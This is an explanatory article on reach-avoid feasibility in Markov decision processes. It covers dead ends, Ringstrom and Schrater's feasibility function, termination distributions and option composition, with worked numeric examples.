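# Reach-avoid feasibility: the probability that a policy achieves its goal before the goal becomes unreachable

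## What does it mean for a goal to become unreachable?

Reach-avoid feasibility is the probability that a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, achieves its goal before it violates a constraint and before the goal becomes unreachable. For example, a taxi must drive from one place to a second and then to a third. *Actions You Can Handle* (2021), a paper on verifying the plans that AI systems make, points out that such a plan can be valid at the outset and still fail because the first leg burns more fuel than expected. If the taxi reaches the second place with too little fuel for the remaining leg, and nobody sells fuel along the way, the goal has become unreachable, even though the taxi has not crashed and its driver has broken no rule.

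The driver can no longer complete the trip once the fuel falls below what the rest of the route needs, even though the engine may run for another hour. An observer who watches only for arrivals and accidents sees nothing wrong during that hour. It therefore helps to count three possible endings: the policy achieves the goal, it violates a constraint, or it enters a state from which no policy can achieve the goal.

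### The model

A *state* is a description of the situation that is complete enough to predict what can happen next. The taxi's state must include its fuel as well as its position, because fuel limits how far it can go. *A Heuristic Search Approach to Planning with Continuous Resources in Stochastic Domains* (2014), a paper on planning for rovers, therefore includes resources in the state. This makes the set of states larger, but it lets decisions depend on the resources left and allows consumption to be random. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (Hoshino and Nakahira, 2026) handles deadlines the same way, by adding the remaining time to the state.

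An *action* is a choice open to the agent in a state, and a *policy* picks an action in each state. A *Markov decision process* is a model of states, actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

The reach-avoid problem needs only two sets of states: a *target set*, where the agent has achieved the goal, and an *unsafe set*, where it has violated a constraint. It doesn't need the reward that textbook versions usually attach to each step. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (Ringstrom and Schrater, 2025) uses a more general version, with a goal function f_g that gives the probability that the goal is satisfied at a given state and action, and a constraint function f_c that gives the probability that no constraint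 is violated there. The two-set version is the case where both functions take only the values zero and one.

### Dead ends

Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define a *dead end* as a state from which every policy has zero probability of reaching the goal. One of their examples resembles the taxi. A music fan has an expensive concert ticket and remembers only on the day of the concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly arrive on time but is very expensive. A regular airline is much cheaper but has a layover, and a fan who misses the connection misses the concert and loses the price of the ticket, though nobody is hurt.

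The definition is a strong condition because it covers every policy. A driver who turns the wrong way is not in a dead end if turning back still works, because another policy has a chance of reaching the goal even if the driver's present policy has none. Whether a state is a dead end also depends on the goal and the constraints. The stranded taxi would have succeeded if the second place had been its destination. If the only road to the target crosses the unsafe set, a reckless driver could still get through, but no policy can achieve the goal without a violation, so every state before the crossing is also a dead end.

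A designer specifies the constraints, but dead ends follow from the dynamics. Kolobov and colleagues note that planners are not given the set of dead ends in advance and must infer it while planning. In *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, Hoffmann (2011) studied planners that estimate the distance to the goal by solving an easier problem, in which actions keep their useful effects and destroy nothing. For example, a taxi with one unit of fuel and two legs to go, each needing one unit, cannot finish its trip. In the easier problem, the first leg does not use up the fuel, so the trip looks possible. Hoffmann calls such a state an unrecognized dead end. He proved that 24 of 30 benchmark domains contain none, but in the other six the estimate can miss a dead end.

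Being good at the intermediate steps does not help much either. In *Landmark-Assisted Monte Carlo Planning*, Chan, Roberts and Nau (2025) use landmarks as subgoals. Landmarks are conditions that every successful run must satisfy at some point. A planner that pursues one landmark at a time can reach it in a way that makes a later landmark or the final goal unreachable. Their algorithm therefore weighs progress towards the next landmark against progress towards the final goal, and they found that the best weighting varies from problem to problem.

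Some dead ends can't be ruled out, whatever the agent does. In Tireworld, a standard test problem for planning under uncertainty, a car drives between towns and may get a flat tyre on any move. *mGPT* (2011), which describes a planner of that name, says that dead ends occur where the car has a flat and no spare is available, and that some of them are unavoidable. If each move brings a flat with probability 0.15, a car without a spare completes a nine-move trip with probability 0.85⁹, or about 0.23. A longer route past towns that stock spare tyres can easily do better, so the shortest path may not give the best chance of reaching the goal.

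### When a run ends

A policy runs until a *termination event*, which is the first success, constraint violation or entry into a dead end. Ringstrom and Schrater treat entry into a dead end as a separate, third stopping condition and build it into an *option*, the reinforcement learning term for a policy together with a rule for when it stops.

Many authors let a run end in only two ways, success or failure. *Hierarchical Vision Language Action Model Using Success and Failure Demonstrations* (2025), a robotics paper, stops a run when the robot first enters either a target set or a failure set, and defines the failure set as one that no option can leave. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes a robot crossing dangerous terrain to reach a recharging station, and treats running out of energy as an unrecoverable error state.

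Merging the two kinds of failure doesn't change the probability of success, because a run that ends in a dead end fails under either label. The distinction matters to anyone who has to deal with the failure afterwards, since a stranded taxi is easier to recover than a crashed one. A modeller who adds dead ends to the failure set by hand also has to know them beforehand, and planners usually lack that knowledge.

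### Reachability, safety and reach-avoid

The *reach-avoid problem* is to determine whether an agent can reach the target without first entering the unsafe set. It combines *reachability*, which is whether the agent can reach the target, with *safety*, which is whether it can stay out of the unsafe set. Control theorists also call safety *invariance*.

*Probabilistic Reachability and Invariance Computation of Stochastic Systems using Linear Programming* (Schmid and Lygeros, 2022) defines safety, reachability, and reach-avoid as probabilities over a fixed number of steps. Safety is the probability that every state lies in the safe set. Reachability is the probability that at least one state lies in the target set. Reach-avoid is the probability that some state lies in the target set and every state up to that one is safe, regardless of which states follow.

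The probabilities of reachability and safety can be calculated from each other, because a run reaches a set exactly when it fails to stay outside that set for the whole period. Schmid and Lygeros conclude that the highest achievable probability of reaching a set equals one minus the lowest achievable probability of staying outside it. For example, if the policy most likely to reach the target has a 0.3 chance of staying outside it, the highest achievable probability of reaching it is 0.7.

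The combined problem does not reduce to the other two in this way. Suppose a robot and its target are on opposite sides of a river, and the only way across is a forbidden bridge. The robot can be certain of reaching the target if it crosses the bridge, or certain of staying safe if it stands still, but its probability of reaching the target safely is zero. High probabilities of reaching the target and of staying safe therefore don't imply a high probability of doing both, because each may require a different policy.

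A three-state example by Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, shows a milder conflict between safety and reaching the target. In the first state the agent can wait, which changes nothing, or try. With one choice of their parameter, a try leaves the agent where it is with probability 0.9, takes it to the target with probability 0.08 and takes it to the unsafe state with probability 0.02. An agent that keeps trying eventually reaches one of the two, and since the odds on each try are four to one, it reaches the target with probability 0.8. An agent that waits forever is safe but never reaches the target, so a policy chosen only for safety would wait. That policy has no chance of success, but the agent is not in a dead end, since it could start trying at any time and still reach the target with probability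 0.8. Its run also has no termination event, a possibility that *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* rules out by assumption.

Authors differ on when the agent must be in the target. *The Linear Programming Approach to Reach-Avoid Problems for Markov Decision Processes* (Kariotoglou, Kamgarpour and colleagues, 2014) maximises the probability that the agent is there at a given time, having stayed safe until then. *The Stochastic Reach-Avoid Problem and Set Characterization for Diffusions* (Mohajerin Esfahani, Chatterjee and Lygeros, 2012) covers both that version and one in which the agent can arrive at any time up to the deadline. The second version suits tasks such as making a delivery or getting to a concert, where arriving early is acceptable.

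### One problem under several names

Researchers in control theory, probabilistic planning and reinforcement learning each arrived at this problem and gave it different names. Control theorists call it "reach-avoid", and Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues list air traffic management and the security of power networks among its uses. When nothing is random, control theorists call the set of starting states from which the problem can be solved a capture basin, and Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is one family of methods for finding such sets. The problem is called constrained reachability in formal verification, according to *Sampling-based Approximations with Quantitative Performance for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problem* (2014). Planning researchers such as Kolobov and colleagues use MAXPROB for the task of maximising the probability of reaching the goal. In reinforcement learning, Ringstrom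 and Schrater call the probability itself a cumulative feasibility function and write it as κ.

Control theorists often want the set of starting states from which the agent succeeds with at least some required probability, while planners want the success probability for each state. The difference is minor, because anyone who has the probabilities can find the set by keeping the states that meet the requirement.

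### Values from successors

All of these fields compute the probabilities by *dynamic programming*, which calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. Suppose an action leads to one state with probability 0.7 and to another with probability 0.3, and the agent can achieve the goal from them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.5. The value of the action is then 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. For a fixed policy, this average is the value of the state; for the best policy, the value is the largest such average among the available actions. This calculation relies on the Markov property, which means that how the agent reached a state does not affect its prospects there. With a deadline, the calculation starts at the last step, where the outcome is known, and moves backwards in time, as in the recursions that Schmid and Lygeros use. Without a deadline there is no last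 step, so the usual method is to guess a value for every state and repeatedly update all the values from those of their successors until they converge.

### The two-route example

We can compare the probabilistic methods on one small decision problem with fixed numbers. A robot starts at s0 and has to reach a goal g. The short route runs along a cliff c, and going over the edge violates a constraint. The long route goes through a corridor s1. On both routes, the robot can fall into a pit d. Falling in violates no constraint, but the robot cannot climb out.

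| State | Action | Next state, with its probability |
|---|---|---|
| s0 (start) | short | g 0.6, s0 0.2, c 0.1, d 0.1 |
| s0 (start) | long | s1 0.9, s0 0.1 |
| s1 (corridor) | the only one | g 0.8, s1 0.1, d 0.1 |
| g (goal) | none | the run ends in success |
| c (cliff) | none | the run ends in a violation |
| d (pit) | none | the run ends in a dead end |

In Ringstrom and Schrater's notation, f_g is one at g and zero elsewhere, while f_c is zero at c and one elsewhere. At the pit, d, f_g is zero and f_c is one, as at any harmless state other than the goal, so neither function shows that the goal is unreachable from there. It is unreachable because no sequence of transitions leads from d to g.

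Some steps leave the robot where it was, as when a wheel slips, and it then chooses again. The chance of this is never above 0.2, so every run ends in g, c or d with probability one. A robot that always takes the long route never goes over the cliff, so that route is perfect by the standard of safety, under which ending in the pit is as good as reaching the goal. If only successes count, the pit and the cliff are equally bad. The table does not directly show which route reaches g more often, because the calculation has to include the robot's further tries after a slip.

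## How is the probability of reaching the goal in time defined?

To compare the two routes, we need a formula that accounts for the robot's later tries as well as its first. Ringstrom and Schrater derive one from the goal function f_g and the constraint function f_c for any fixed policy π, such as always taking the short route.

Both functions depend on the action as well as the state. For example, an animal at a lake satisfies its thirst only if it drinks. The function f_c is the probability of *not* violating a constraint.

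### What can happen in one step

At each step, the agent either achieves the goal without a violation, carries on without success or violation, or violates a constraint. The probabilities are:

- achievement function: f1 = f_g f_c
- continuation function: f2 = (1 − f_g) f_c
- violation: 1 − f_c

The three probabilities add up to one. Suppose a robot is trying to take a glass from a crowded shelf. Each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5 and, independently, knocks something over with probability 0.1. Then f1 = 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, f2 is also 0.45, and the remaining 0.1 is the probability of a violation. In half of the violations, the robot gets the glass and knocks something over at the same time. These attempts count as failures because f1 requires that there is no violation. Similarly, in the version with a target set and an unsafe set, a state in both sets counts as unsafe.

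The multiplication is correct only if success and violation are independent given the state and action. The probability of a clean success is 0.4 rather than 0.45 if the robot knocks things over only on attempts that succeed, and 0.5 if it does so only on attempts that fail. A modeller can avoid the problem by giving each combination of outcomes its own next state, where f_g and f_c are each zero or one.

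Ringstrom and Schrater also multiply probabilities when constraints apply to separate parts of the state. If a taxi avoids a collision with probability 0.9 and avoids overheating with probability 0.95, then f_c is 0.855. Violating any one constraint ends the run, so f_c is zero if any one violation is certain.

### From a single run to a recursion

Suppose first that we know which states x0, x1, x2 and so on the agent will pass through. For its first success to come at step t, it must carry on at every earlier step and then achieve the goal at step t. The probability of this is

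f2(x0) × f2(x1) × … × f2(x_{t−1}) × f1(x_t).

For the glass, assuming that every attempt has the same odds, the first success comes on the first attempt with probability 0.45, on the second with probability 0.45² ≈ 0.20, and on the third with probability 0.45³ ≈ 0.09. A run can have only one first success, so we can add these up to get the probability of ever succeeding:

κ(x0) = f1(x0) + f2(x0) f1(x1) + f2(x0) f2(x1) f1(x2) + …

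Every term after the first contains f2(x0). If we take that factor out, what remains is the same sum, starting from x1 instead of x0. Therefore

κ(x0) = f1(x0) + f2(x0) κ(x1).

For the glass, κ is the same before every attempt, so κ = 0.45 + 0.45κ, which gives κ = 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. A designer willing to accept a broken vase along with the glass would replace f1 with f_g = 0.5, raising the result to about 0.91. The treatment of simultaneous events can therefore noticeably change the probability.

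In general the next state is random, and we have to average over the possibilities. This gives the recursion for a fixed policy:

κ_π(x) = f1(x, π(x)) + f2(x, π(x)) E[κ_π(x′)],

where x′ is the next state and E is the average over its probabilities under the policy. In words, the agent succeeds if it achieves the goal now without a violation, or if it does neither now and succeeds later. The plus sign stands for "or", which is legitimate because the two cases can't both happen, and the multiplication stands for "and".

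### Solving the two routes

In the two-route example, f1 is one at the goal g and zero everywhere else. At the start s0 and in the corridor s1, f2 is one, so the value of each is the average value of its successors. The goal has value one. The cliff has value zero because f1 and f2 are both zero there, and the pit has value zero because the robot can never leave it.

For the short route, the recursion at s0 is

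κ(s0) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × κ(s0) + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.

Moving the slip to the left gives 0.8 κ(s0) = 0.6, so the short route succeeds with probability 0.6/0.8 = 0.75.

On the long route, the corridor satisfies κ(s1) = 0.8 + 0.1 κ(s1), so κ(s1) = 0.8/0.9 = 8/9. At the start, κ(s0) = 0.9 κ(s1) + 0.1 κ(s0), so κ(s0) is also 8/9, or about 0.89. The two values are equal because slipping at the start only delays the robot, and there is no deadline. The long route reaches the goal more often and never takes the robot over the cliff.

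The recursion does not determine the pit's value, κ(d). Since f1 = 0 and f2 = 1 there, and the next state is always the pit, the recursion becomes κ(d) = κ(d), which any number satisfies. If we had set κ(d) to one, all the equations would still hold, but the short route would appear to succeed with probability 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. The correct value is zero because the robot never achieves the goal from the pit, so every term in the original sum is zero.

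Ringstrom and Schrater acknowledge that their equations can have several solutions, and say that only a calculation that starts from zero is guaranteed to give the true probability. Starting from zero works because each round of updates adds one more step of the sum. For the short route, the probability of reaching the goal within one, two and three moves is 0.6, 0.72 and 0.744, which approaches 0.75 from below. For the long route, it is 0, 0.72 and 0.864, which approaches 8/9. A calculation that starts too high can get stuck above the true probability.

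Alternatively, we can set κ to zero in advance wherever success is impossible and solve the remaining equations directly. Ringstrom and Schrater do this in their appendix with a matrix of the expected numbers of visits to each state before the run ends. On the short route, the robot visits s0 an average of 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, counting the first visit. Each visit leads straight to the goal with probability 0.6, so the probability of reaching the goal is again 1.25 × 0.6 = 0.75.

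### Why "before it becomes unreachable" does not change the probability

Reach-avoid feasibility requires the agent to succeed before the goal becomes unreachable, but the recursion doesn't need a separate condition for this. By the definition of κ_π, a run that enters a state where κ_π is zero has zero probability of succeeding from there. Runs that reach the goal after it has become unreachable therefore add nothing to the total probability.

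A goal may become unreachable after a policy achieves it. For example, nobody can attend a concert once it is over, including the people who were there. This doesn't count as a failure for them because their run ended when they achieved the goal.

Under the longer wording, a robot fails on the step when it falls into the pit, because it can no longer reach the goal. If we only asked whether the robot reaches the goal, we could only say that it had not reached it yet, even after a million steps. Someone who has computed κ can stop the run at the point of failure and send help, or give the robot a different task. Ringstrom and Schrater use the same test before a run starts. If an option's goal is infeasible from its starting state, the option ends immediately, so a planner can discard it.

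### Unreachable under one policy or under all

The goal is unreachable from a state x under the policy π if κ_π(x) = 0, and under every policy if κ*(x) = 0, where κ* is the highest probability that any policy can achieve. Dead ends are the states where κ* is zero.

Suppose the robot could also wait at s0. If it always waits, it has no chance of success, like the waiting agent in the three-state example. But it is not in a dead end, because the long route would still succeed with probability 8/9. Its recursion is κ(s0) = κ(s0), as in the pit, and the correct value is again zero. So we can't tell from a single policy's values whether a state is a dead end or the policy is bad. The waiting robot only needs a new policy, while the robot in the pit needs a ladder or a different goal.

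The argument about the two wordings works for both senses, because a run that enters a dead end has no chance under its own policy either. But the choice of sense affects when a run stops. If we stop it as soon as κ_π is zero, the waiting robot stops immediately and another policy can take over. If we stop it only when κ* is zero, the waiting robot never stops, so the probabilities of success, violation and entry into a dead end no longer add up to one. Ringstrom and Schrater use κ*, which is reasonable in their setting because they apply the rule to a policy that maximises the probability of success, and for such a policy the two values are equal.

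With a deadline, the waiting robot's state includes the number of moves left. If it has to arrive within ten moves, it is in a dead end after waiting ten times, even though its position hasn't changed.

### The goal-probability function

Planning researchers had already defined almost the same quantity. For a policy π, Kolobov and colleagues define the *goal-probability function* P^π(s), which, like κ, adds up the probabilities that the agent first reaches a goal state at each possible time t.

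Their definition differs mainly in having no constraint function. In their model, an aeroplane that crashes in a storm has reached a dead end like any other. We can reproduce κ_π by treating every constraint violation as a move to a state that the agent can never leave. In the two-route example, the cliff is already such a state, so P^π is 0.75 for the short route and 8/9 for the long one.

The same construction works when f_g and f_c are probabilities between zero and one. We add one final state for success and one for violation. From each original state, the agent moves to the success state with probability f1, moves to the violation state with probability 1 − f_c, and otherwise follows the original dynamics. The probability of reaching the success state is then κ_π. Ringstrom and Schrater's appendix contains essentially this construction, but with separate final states for different places,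 to preserve where each run ended. So for the probability of success alone, κ_π is a goal-probability function on a slightly larger model. I think the difference in notation matters little, except that a separate f_c makes it easier to tell violations from other failures.

Kolobov and colleagues also suggest interpreting one minus P*, where P* is the highest goal probability, as the smallest probability of running into a dead end under any policy. This is correct if we compare only policies whose runs are certain to end in the goal or a dead end. It isn't quite right if the agent can wait forever, because an agent that does so never enters a dead end, even if P* is only 8/9.

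### How the term "feasibility function" changed

The term comes from a series of papers by Thomas Ringstrom and several co-authors, and its meaning has changed over time. In the first version, *Constraint Satisfaction Propagation*, Ringstrom and Schrater (2019) divided time into periods during which obstacles stay fixed. They defined the feasibility function as the probability that an agent that starts at the beginning of a given period and acts optimally will reach a given goal before its deadline. In their example, a detective has to question two witnesses before they leave town and then arrest two suspects before they flee, while traffic blocks different roads at different times of day.

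In the recursion, the agent can head for the goal in the current period, or go to an intermediate place and continue from there in the next. Suppose the detective has a 0.5 chance of reaching a witness in time by driving there directly. She can also go by way of a junction, with a 0.9 chance of reaching it before the traffic changes and then a 0.8 chance of reaching the witness in time. The second plan succeeds with probability 0.72, which is higher, so the feasibility is 0.72. The calculation gives obstacles infinite cost when it computes the routes, instead of using a separate constraint function. When travel times are random, its results are estimates of the probability, because it approximates the distribution of arrival times from their mean and variance.

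The deadline can change which policy is better. In the two-route example, a robot with only one move can reach the goal only by the short route. With two moves, its probability of reaching the goal in time is 0.72 on either route, and with three moves, the probability is higher on the long route.

Ringstrom, Hasanbeig and Abate (2020) dropped the deadlines in *Jump Operator Planning*. They credit the 2019 paper with the idea of a feasibility function, but theirs gives the probability that a policy for one particular goal, starting from a given state and action, eventually ends at a given final state and action and completes the goal there. A planner can use this function to jump from the start of a policy to its end without simulating the steps in between, and to combine several such policies into a longer plan.

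Their main theory assumes deterministic transitions and shortest-path policies, so feasibility depends mostly on whether one subgoal can be reached from another. In one of their examples, an agent can climb down a cliff but not back up, so it has to do an errand at the top before one at the bottom. They show that a solution to one set of errands can carry over to another if the same subgoals are reachable from each other, even when the distances differ, although the route may no longer be the shortest.

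*Reward is not Necessary* (Ringstrom, 2022) reintroduced time, with equations for an operator that maps a starting state and time to the final states and times of a policy that completes a goal. The approach allows tasks that change over time or depend on what the agent has already done. The paper applied it to an agent with a simulated physiology, whose internal state can become trapped if the agent doesn't pursue its goals.

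The 2025 paper by Ringstrom and Schrater added constraints to the definition through f_c and presented a stationary version, in which the dynamics do not depend on time. It also distinguished the *cumulative* feasibility function κ, which gives a single probability for each starting state, from the *state-time* feasibility function, which gives the probability of a first success at each place and time. Summing the state-time probabilities gives κ. The 2020 feasibility function is closer to the state-time function because it also includes where the policy ends, while the 2019 function is closer to κ.

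The underlying recursion predates all of these papers. Ringstrom and Schrater (2019) credit Abate and colleagues with formulating it in 2008 to analyse the safety of systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches.

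## How does it give a distribution over how, where and when a policy ends?

The feasibility κ_π(x) is a sum over all the places and times at which the policy could succeed. Keeping the terms of the sum separate also shows where and when success is likely. Ringstrom and Schrater do this for both success and failure, which gives a probability for each possible ending of a run.

Someone who has to act after the policy stops needs this distribution. For example, a dispatcher who knows only that a taxi will arrive with probability 0.9 can't book its next passenger, because she doesn't know where or when it will arrive. She also needs to know where to send a tow truck if the taxi breaks down.

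### Where and when the policy succeeds

Let η⁺(x_f, t | x) be the probability that an agent that starts in state x first achieves its goal in state x_f, after t steps, without violating a constraint. At time zero the agent can only succeed where it already is:

η⁺(x_f, 0 | x) = f1(x, π(x)) if x_f = x, and 0 otherwise.

To succeed later, it has to carry on now and then succeed from the next state with one step fewer to go:

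η⁺(x_f, t | x) = f2(x, π(x)) E[η⁺(x_f, t − 1 | x′)].

This is the recursion for κ_π, except that it follows one ending at a time.

In the two-route example, a robot at the goal g has already succeeded, so η⁺(g, 0 | g) = 1. On the short route, a robot at s0 reaches g in one step with probability 0.6. It takes exactly two steps if it slips once and then makes the move, which has probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. In general, it succeeds at step t with probability 0.6 × 0.2^(t−1).

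### Where and when it fails

The failure function η⁻(x_f, t | x) gives the probability that the run ends in failure at x_f after t steps. A policy can fail immediately for two reasons. It may violate a constraint, which has probability 1 − f_c, or it may be in a state where κ* is zero, in which case it stops with certainty. The value at time zero is therefore

- η⁻(x, 0 | x) = 1 − f_c(x, π(x)) if κ*(x) > 0
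- η⁻(x, 0 | x) = 1 if κ*(x) = 0

and η⁻(x_f, 0 | x) is zero for any other x_f. Later failures follow the same recursion as later successes:

η⁻(x_f, t | x) = f2(x, π(x)) E[η⁻(x_f, t − 1 | x′)] if κ*(x) > 0, and 0 if κ*(x) = 0.

The third stopping condition, entry into a dead end, is met when κ* is zero. It ends the run at the pit on the step when the robot falls in. Without this condition, a robot that fell into the pit would appear in neither η⁺ nor η⁻.

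The rule depends on κ*, so a planner has to compute κ* as well. Ringstrom and Schrater's algorithm updates κ*, the policy and both parts of η in a single loop. Since κ* starts at zero everywhere, the algorithm treats distant states as dead ends until a positive probability of success has spread back to them from the goal.

The paper's recursion for η⁻ lacks the final clause, which sets the probability of later failure to zero once the agent is in a dead end. Without that clause, a robot in the pit would be counted as failing at step 0, again at step 1, and so on, and its total probability of failure would grow without limit. The paper's verbal description of the process includes the missing factor, so this looks like an error in the formula rather than the idea.

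The function η⁻ combines violations and dead ends. In the two-route example, we can tell them apart by the final state. If f_c takes values between zero and one, a modeller can run the recursion once for each kind of failure.

The sum η = η⁺ + η⁻ is the *termination distribution*. Ringstrom and Schrater call it a *state-time option kernel*, where a kernel is a table that gives the probability of each possible outcome from each starting state.

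### The endings of the two routes

This table gives the termination distribution for both routes, starting from s0:

| Step | Short: goal | Short: cliff | Short: pit | Long: goal | Long: pit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.024 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.144 | 0.018 |
| 4 or later | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.003 |
| Total | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.889 | 0.111 |

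The long route takes at least two moves, and the robot finishes it in two with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. To finish at step 3, the robot has to slip once, either at the start or in the corridor. Each case has probability 0.072, for a total of 0.144.

The robot ends up in the pit almost equally often on both routes, so most of the difference in their success probabilities comes from the cliff. If somebody installs a ladder in the pit and we count a rescued robot as a success, the short route succeeds with probability 0.875 and the long route with certainty. We could not have calculated these new probabilities from the κ values alone, which were 0.75 and 0.889.

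The operator can also use the end times to decide when to go and look for the robot. After three steps on the short route, the robot is still moving with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, so if it hasn't reported its arrival by then, it has almost certainly failed.

### Do the probabilities add up to one?

In the table they do. Ringstrom and Schrater claim that this is true in general, and that the success part adds up to κ* and the failure part to 1 − κ*. They say the proofs in their appendix are under peer review and that they have also checked the results by computation.

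The proof starts from the model with two final states added for each original state, a success copy and a failure copy. This model is an *absorbing Markov chain*, a random process with some states that it can never leave. From a state where κ* is zero, the process always moves to that state's failure copy.

Let N be the matrix of probabilities for moves between original states, and let S and F be the matrices for moves into the success and failure copies. A run that succeeds at time t makes t ordinary moves and then enters a success copy. So η⁺ at time t is the matrix N^t S, and similarly η⁻ is N^t F. Adding up the successes over all times gives

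S + NS + N²S + … = (I − N)⁻¹ S,

where I is the identity matrix. The inverse (I − N)⁻¹ is the matrix of expected visits that we have already used to calculate κ for the short route. If we start from s0 and add up the entries of (I − N)⁻¹ S over all final states, we get κ_π(s0).

On that route, the expected number of visits is 0.75 to g, 0.125 to the cliff and 0.125 to the pit. The run ends the first time the robot visits any of these, so each expected number is also the probability that the run ends there. Without the third stopping condition, a robot that entered the pit would stay there forever, so the expected number of visits to the pit would be infinite and the inverse would not exist.

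After any number of steps, the probabilities that the run has succeeded, has failed, or is still going add up to one. The probabilities of all the possible endings therefore add up to one exactly when the probability that the run is still going shrinks to zero. Ringstrom and Schrater argue that it must shrink to zero because every state with κ* = 0 already counts as a failure, so the agent has some chance of achieving the goal from every remaining state.

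This argument works if there are finitely many states and the policy attains κ*. From each remaining state, the policy then has a positive chance of succeeding within some number of steps. Let p be the smallest of these chances and n the largest number of steps. In every stretch of n steps, the run ends with probability at least p. The probability that it hasn't ended after k such stretches is at most (1 − p)^k, which goes to zero as k grows.

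But a positive κ* only means that *some* policy can succeed. For the robot that always waits at s0, both parts of the termination distribution are zero at all times.

The distribution can also add up to less than one, because a run may never end. Suppose that each slip on the short route takes the robot into a lay-by. It could drive back to s0, but its policy is to park there. The run then ends at the goal with probability 0.6, at the cliff with probability 0.1 and in the pit with probability 0.1, and it never ends with probability 0.2. Here 1 − κ_π is 0.4, but the failure part adds up to only 0.2. Elsewhere in their paper, Ringstrom and Schrater build a similar distribution for a policy that maximises reward, and note that it won't add up to one if the policy can avoid all the final states forever.

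Choosing the action with the highest value in each state isn't enough to prevent this. A robot that waits once and then takes the long route still succeeds with probability 8/9, so waiting once is as good as leaving immediately. If the robot always breaks this tie by waiting, it never leaves. Ringstrom and Schrater break ties by minimising the expected time to success, but a policy that never succeeds contributes zero to their formula for that time. Their algorithm avoids the problem because it starts from κ* = 0, which makes the computed value of waiting lag one round behind the value of moving.

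For other policies, we can make the probabilities sum to one in three ways. We can add "never ends" as an ending and give it the missing probability. We can set a deadline and count any run still going then as a failure. If there are finitely many states, we can also stop the policy as soon as its own κ_π is zero, so the robot in the lay-by stops when it parks.

With infinitely many states, the total can be less than one even if the policy attains κ*. Suppose a robot's only option is to keep trying until it succeeds. Its first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, its second with probability 1/8, and the probability keeps halving with each attempt. The chance of eventual success is always positive, so the robot never enters a dead end, but with probability about 0.58 it keeps trying forever.

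### Running one policy after another

An agent can start a second option wherever the first one ended. If η₁ and η₂ are the termination distributions of the two options, the distribution for running them in order is

η₁₂(x_f, t | x) = Σ_y Σ_s η₁(y, s | x) η₂(x_f, t − s | y).

Here y is the state in which the first option ends, and s is the number of steps it takes. This is a form of the *Chapman-Kolmogorov equation*, the standard rule for calculating the probability of a transition that passes through an intermediate state. We multiply the probability of each way the first option could end by the probability of what the second option does from there, then add up the results.

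For example, we can split the long route into two options, one from the start to the corridor and one from the corridor to the goal. The first reaches the corridor in one step with probability 0.9 and in two with probability 0.09. The second reaches the goal in one step with probability 0.8 and in two with probability 0.08. The sequence finishes in three steps with probability 0.9 × 0.08 + 0.09 × 0.8 = 0.144, as in the table.

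In this case, we can also multiply the two success probabilities, because the first option has only one possible successful ending. The first option always reaches the corridor and the second succeeds from there with probability 8/9, so the sequence succeeds with probability 1 × 8/9.

Suppose instead that a robot's first option is to enter a building, which it does by the east door with probability 0.6 and by the west door with probability 0.3. Its second option is to find an office, which succeeds with probability 0.5 from the east door and 0.9 from the west door. The probability that both succeed is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.57. The first option's overall success probability of 0.9 isn't enough to calculate this, because the second option's chance of success depends on the door. Multiplying the two options' success probabilities is correct only if the second is equally likely to succeed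 from every place where the first can succeed.

This also means that the best policy for each part may not be the best for the whole. A more careful robot might use only the west door and enter with probability 0.8. It is less likely to enter the building but more likely to reach the office, with probability 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A planner that chose the policy for the first part by its κ alone would choose the wrong one.

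The composition formula includes the first option's failures as well as its successes. Suppose the two-route robot has to reach g and then recharge. It can recharge with probability 0.8 from g and with certainty from the pit, which has a socket. If it takes the short route, it ends up charged with probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.125 = 0.725, but it completes both tasks with probability only 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. Someone who needs both tasks completed should pass only the first option's successful endings to the second option.

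When an option ends with an action that changes the state, such as drinking from a lake, Ringstrom and Schrater apply one more step of the dynamics before the next option starts, so the agent begins it with its thirst already satisfied. In 2019, they calculated the feasibility of a sequence of goals by averaging over the arrival times at each one. The newer formula also averages over places and failures.

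They illustrate composition in a gridworld, a map of square cells, with two groups of three goal cells and some forbidden cells. The agent moves in the intended direction with probability 80%, and it moves in each adjacent direction or stays where it is with probability 6.67% each. They compute one option for each group, combine the two, and plot where and when the sequence ends. The example shows that the calculation can be done with noisy movement, but it doesn't compare the method with other planners.

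A planner can also treat a sequence as a single action. In another of their examples, a driver earns a dollar by collecting passengers from two hotels and taking them to the airport, and needs ten dollars to get into a club. The plan has 32 steps if each pickup or delivery is a separate option, but only 12 if the whole job is one option. With three basic options, there are 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, possible sequences for the first 30 steps. Adding the combined job as a fourth option lets the planner find a way to earn ten dollars among 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences of ten. They warn that a planner that used only combined options could miss solutions to some problems.

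### Splitting up a large state

The termination distribution becomes very large when the state has several parts. With 1,000 positions, 20 levels of thirst and 8 possible records of completed tasks, an animal can be in 160,000 states. Ringstrom and Schrater therefore look for conditions under which a planner can calculate each part separately.

Suppose a robot on the long route starts with ten units of battery and uses one per step. We already know that it reaches the goal at step 3 with probability 0.144. If it does, it must have seven units left. We don't need to know which state it slipped in, because the battery level depends only on how long it has been moving. Their simplest version of the *factorisation theorem* generalises this:

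η(z_f, x_f, t | z, x) = η_π(x_f, t | x) × Π_k ρ_k(z_f^k | z^k, t).

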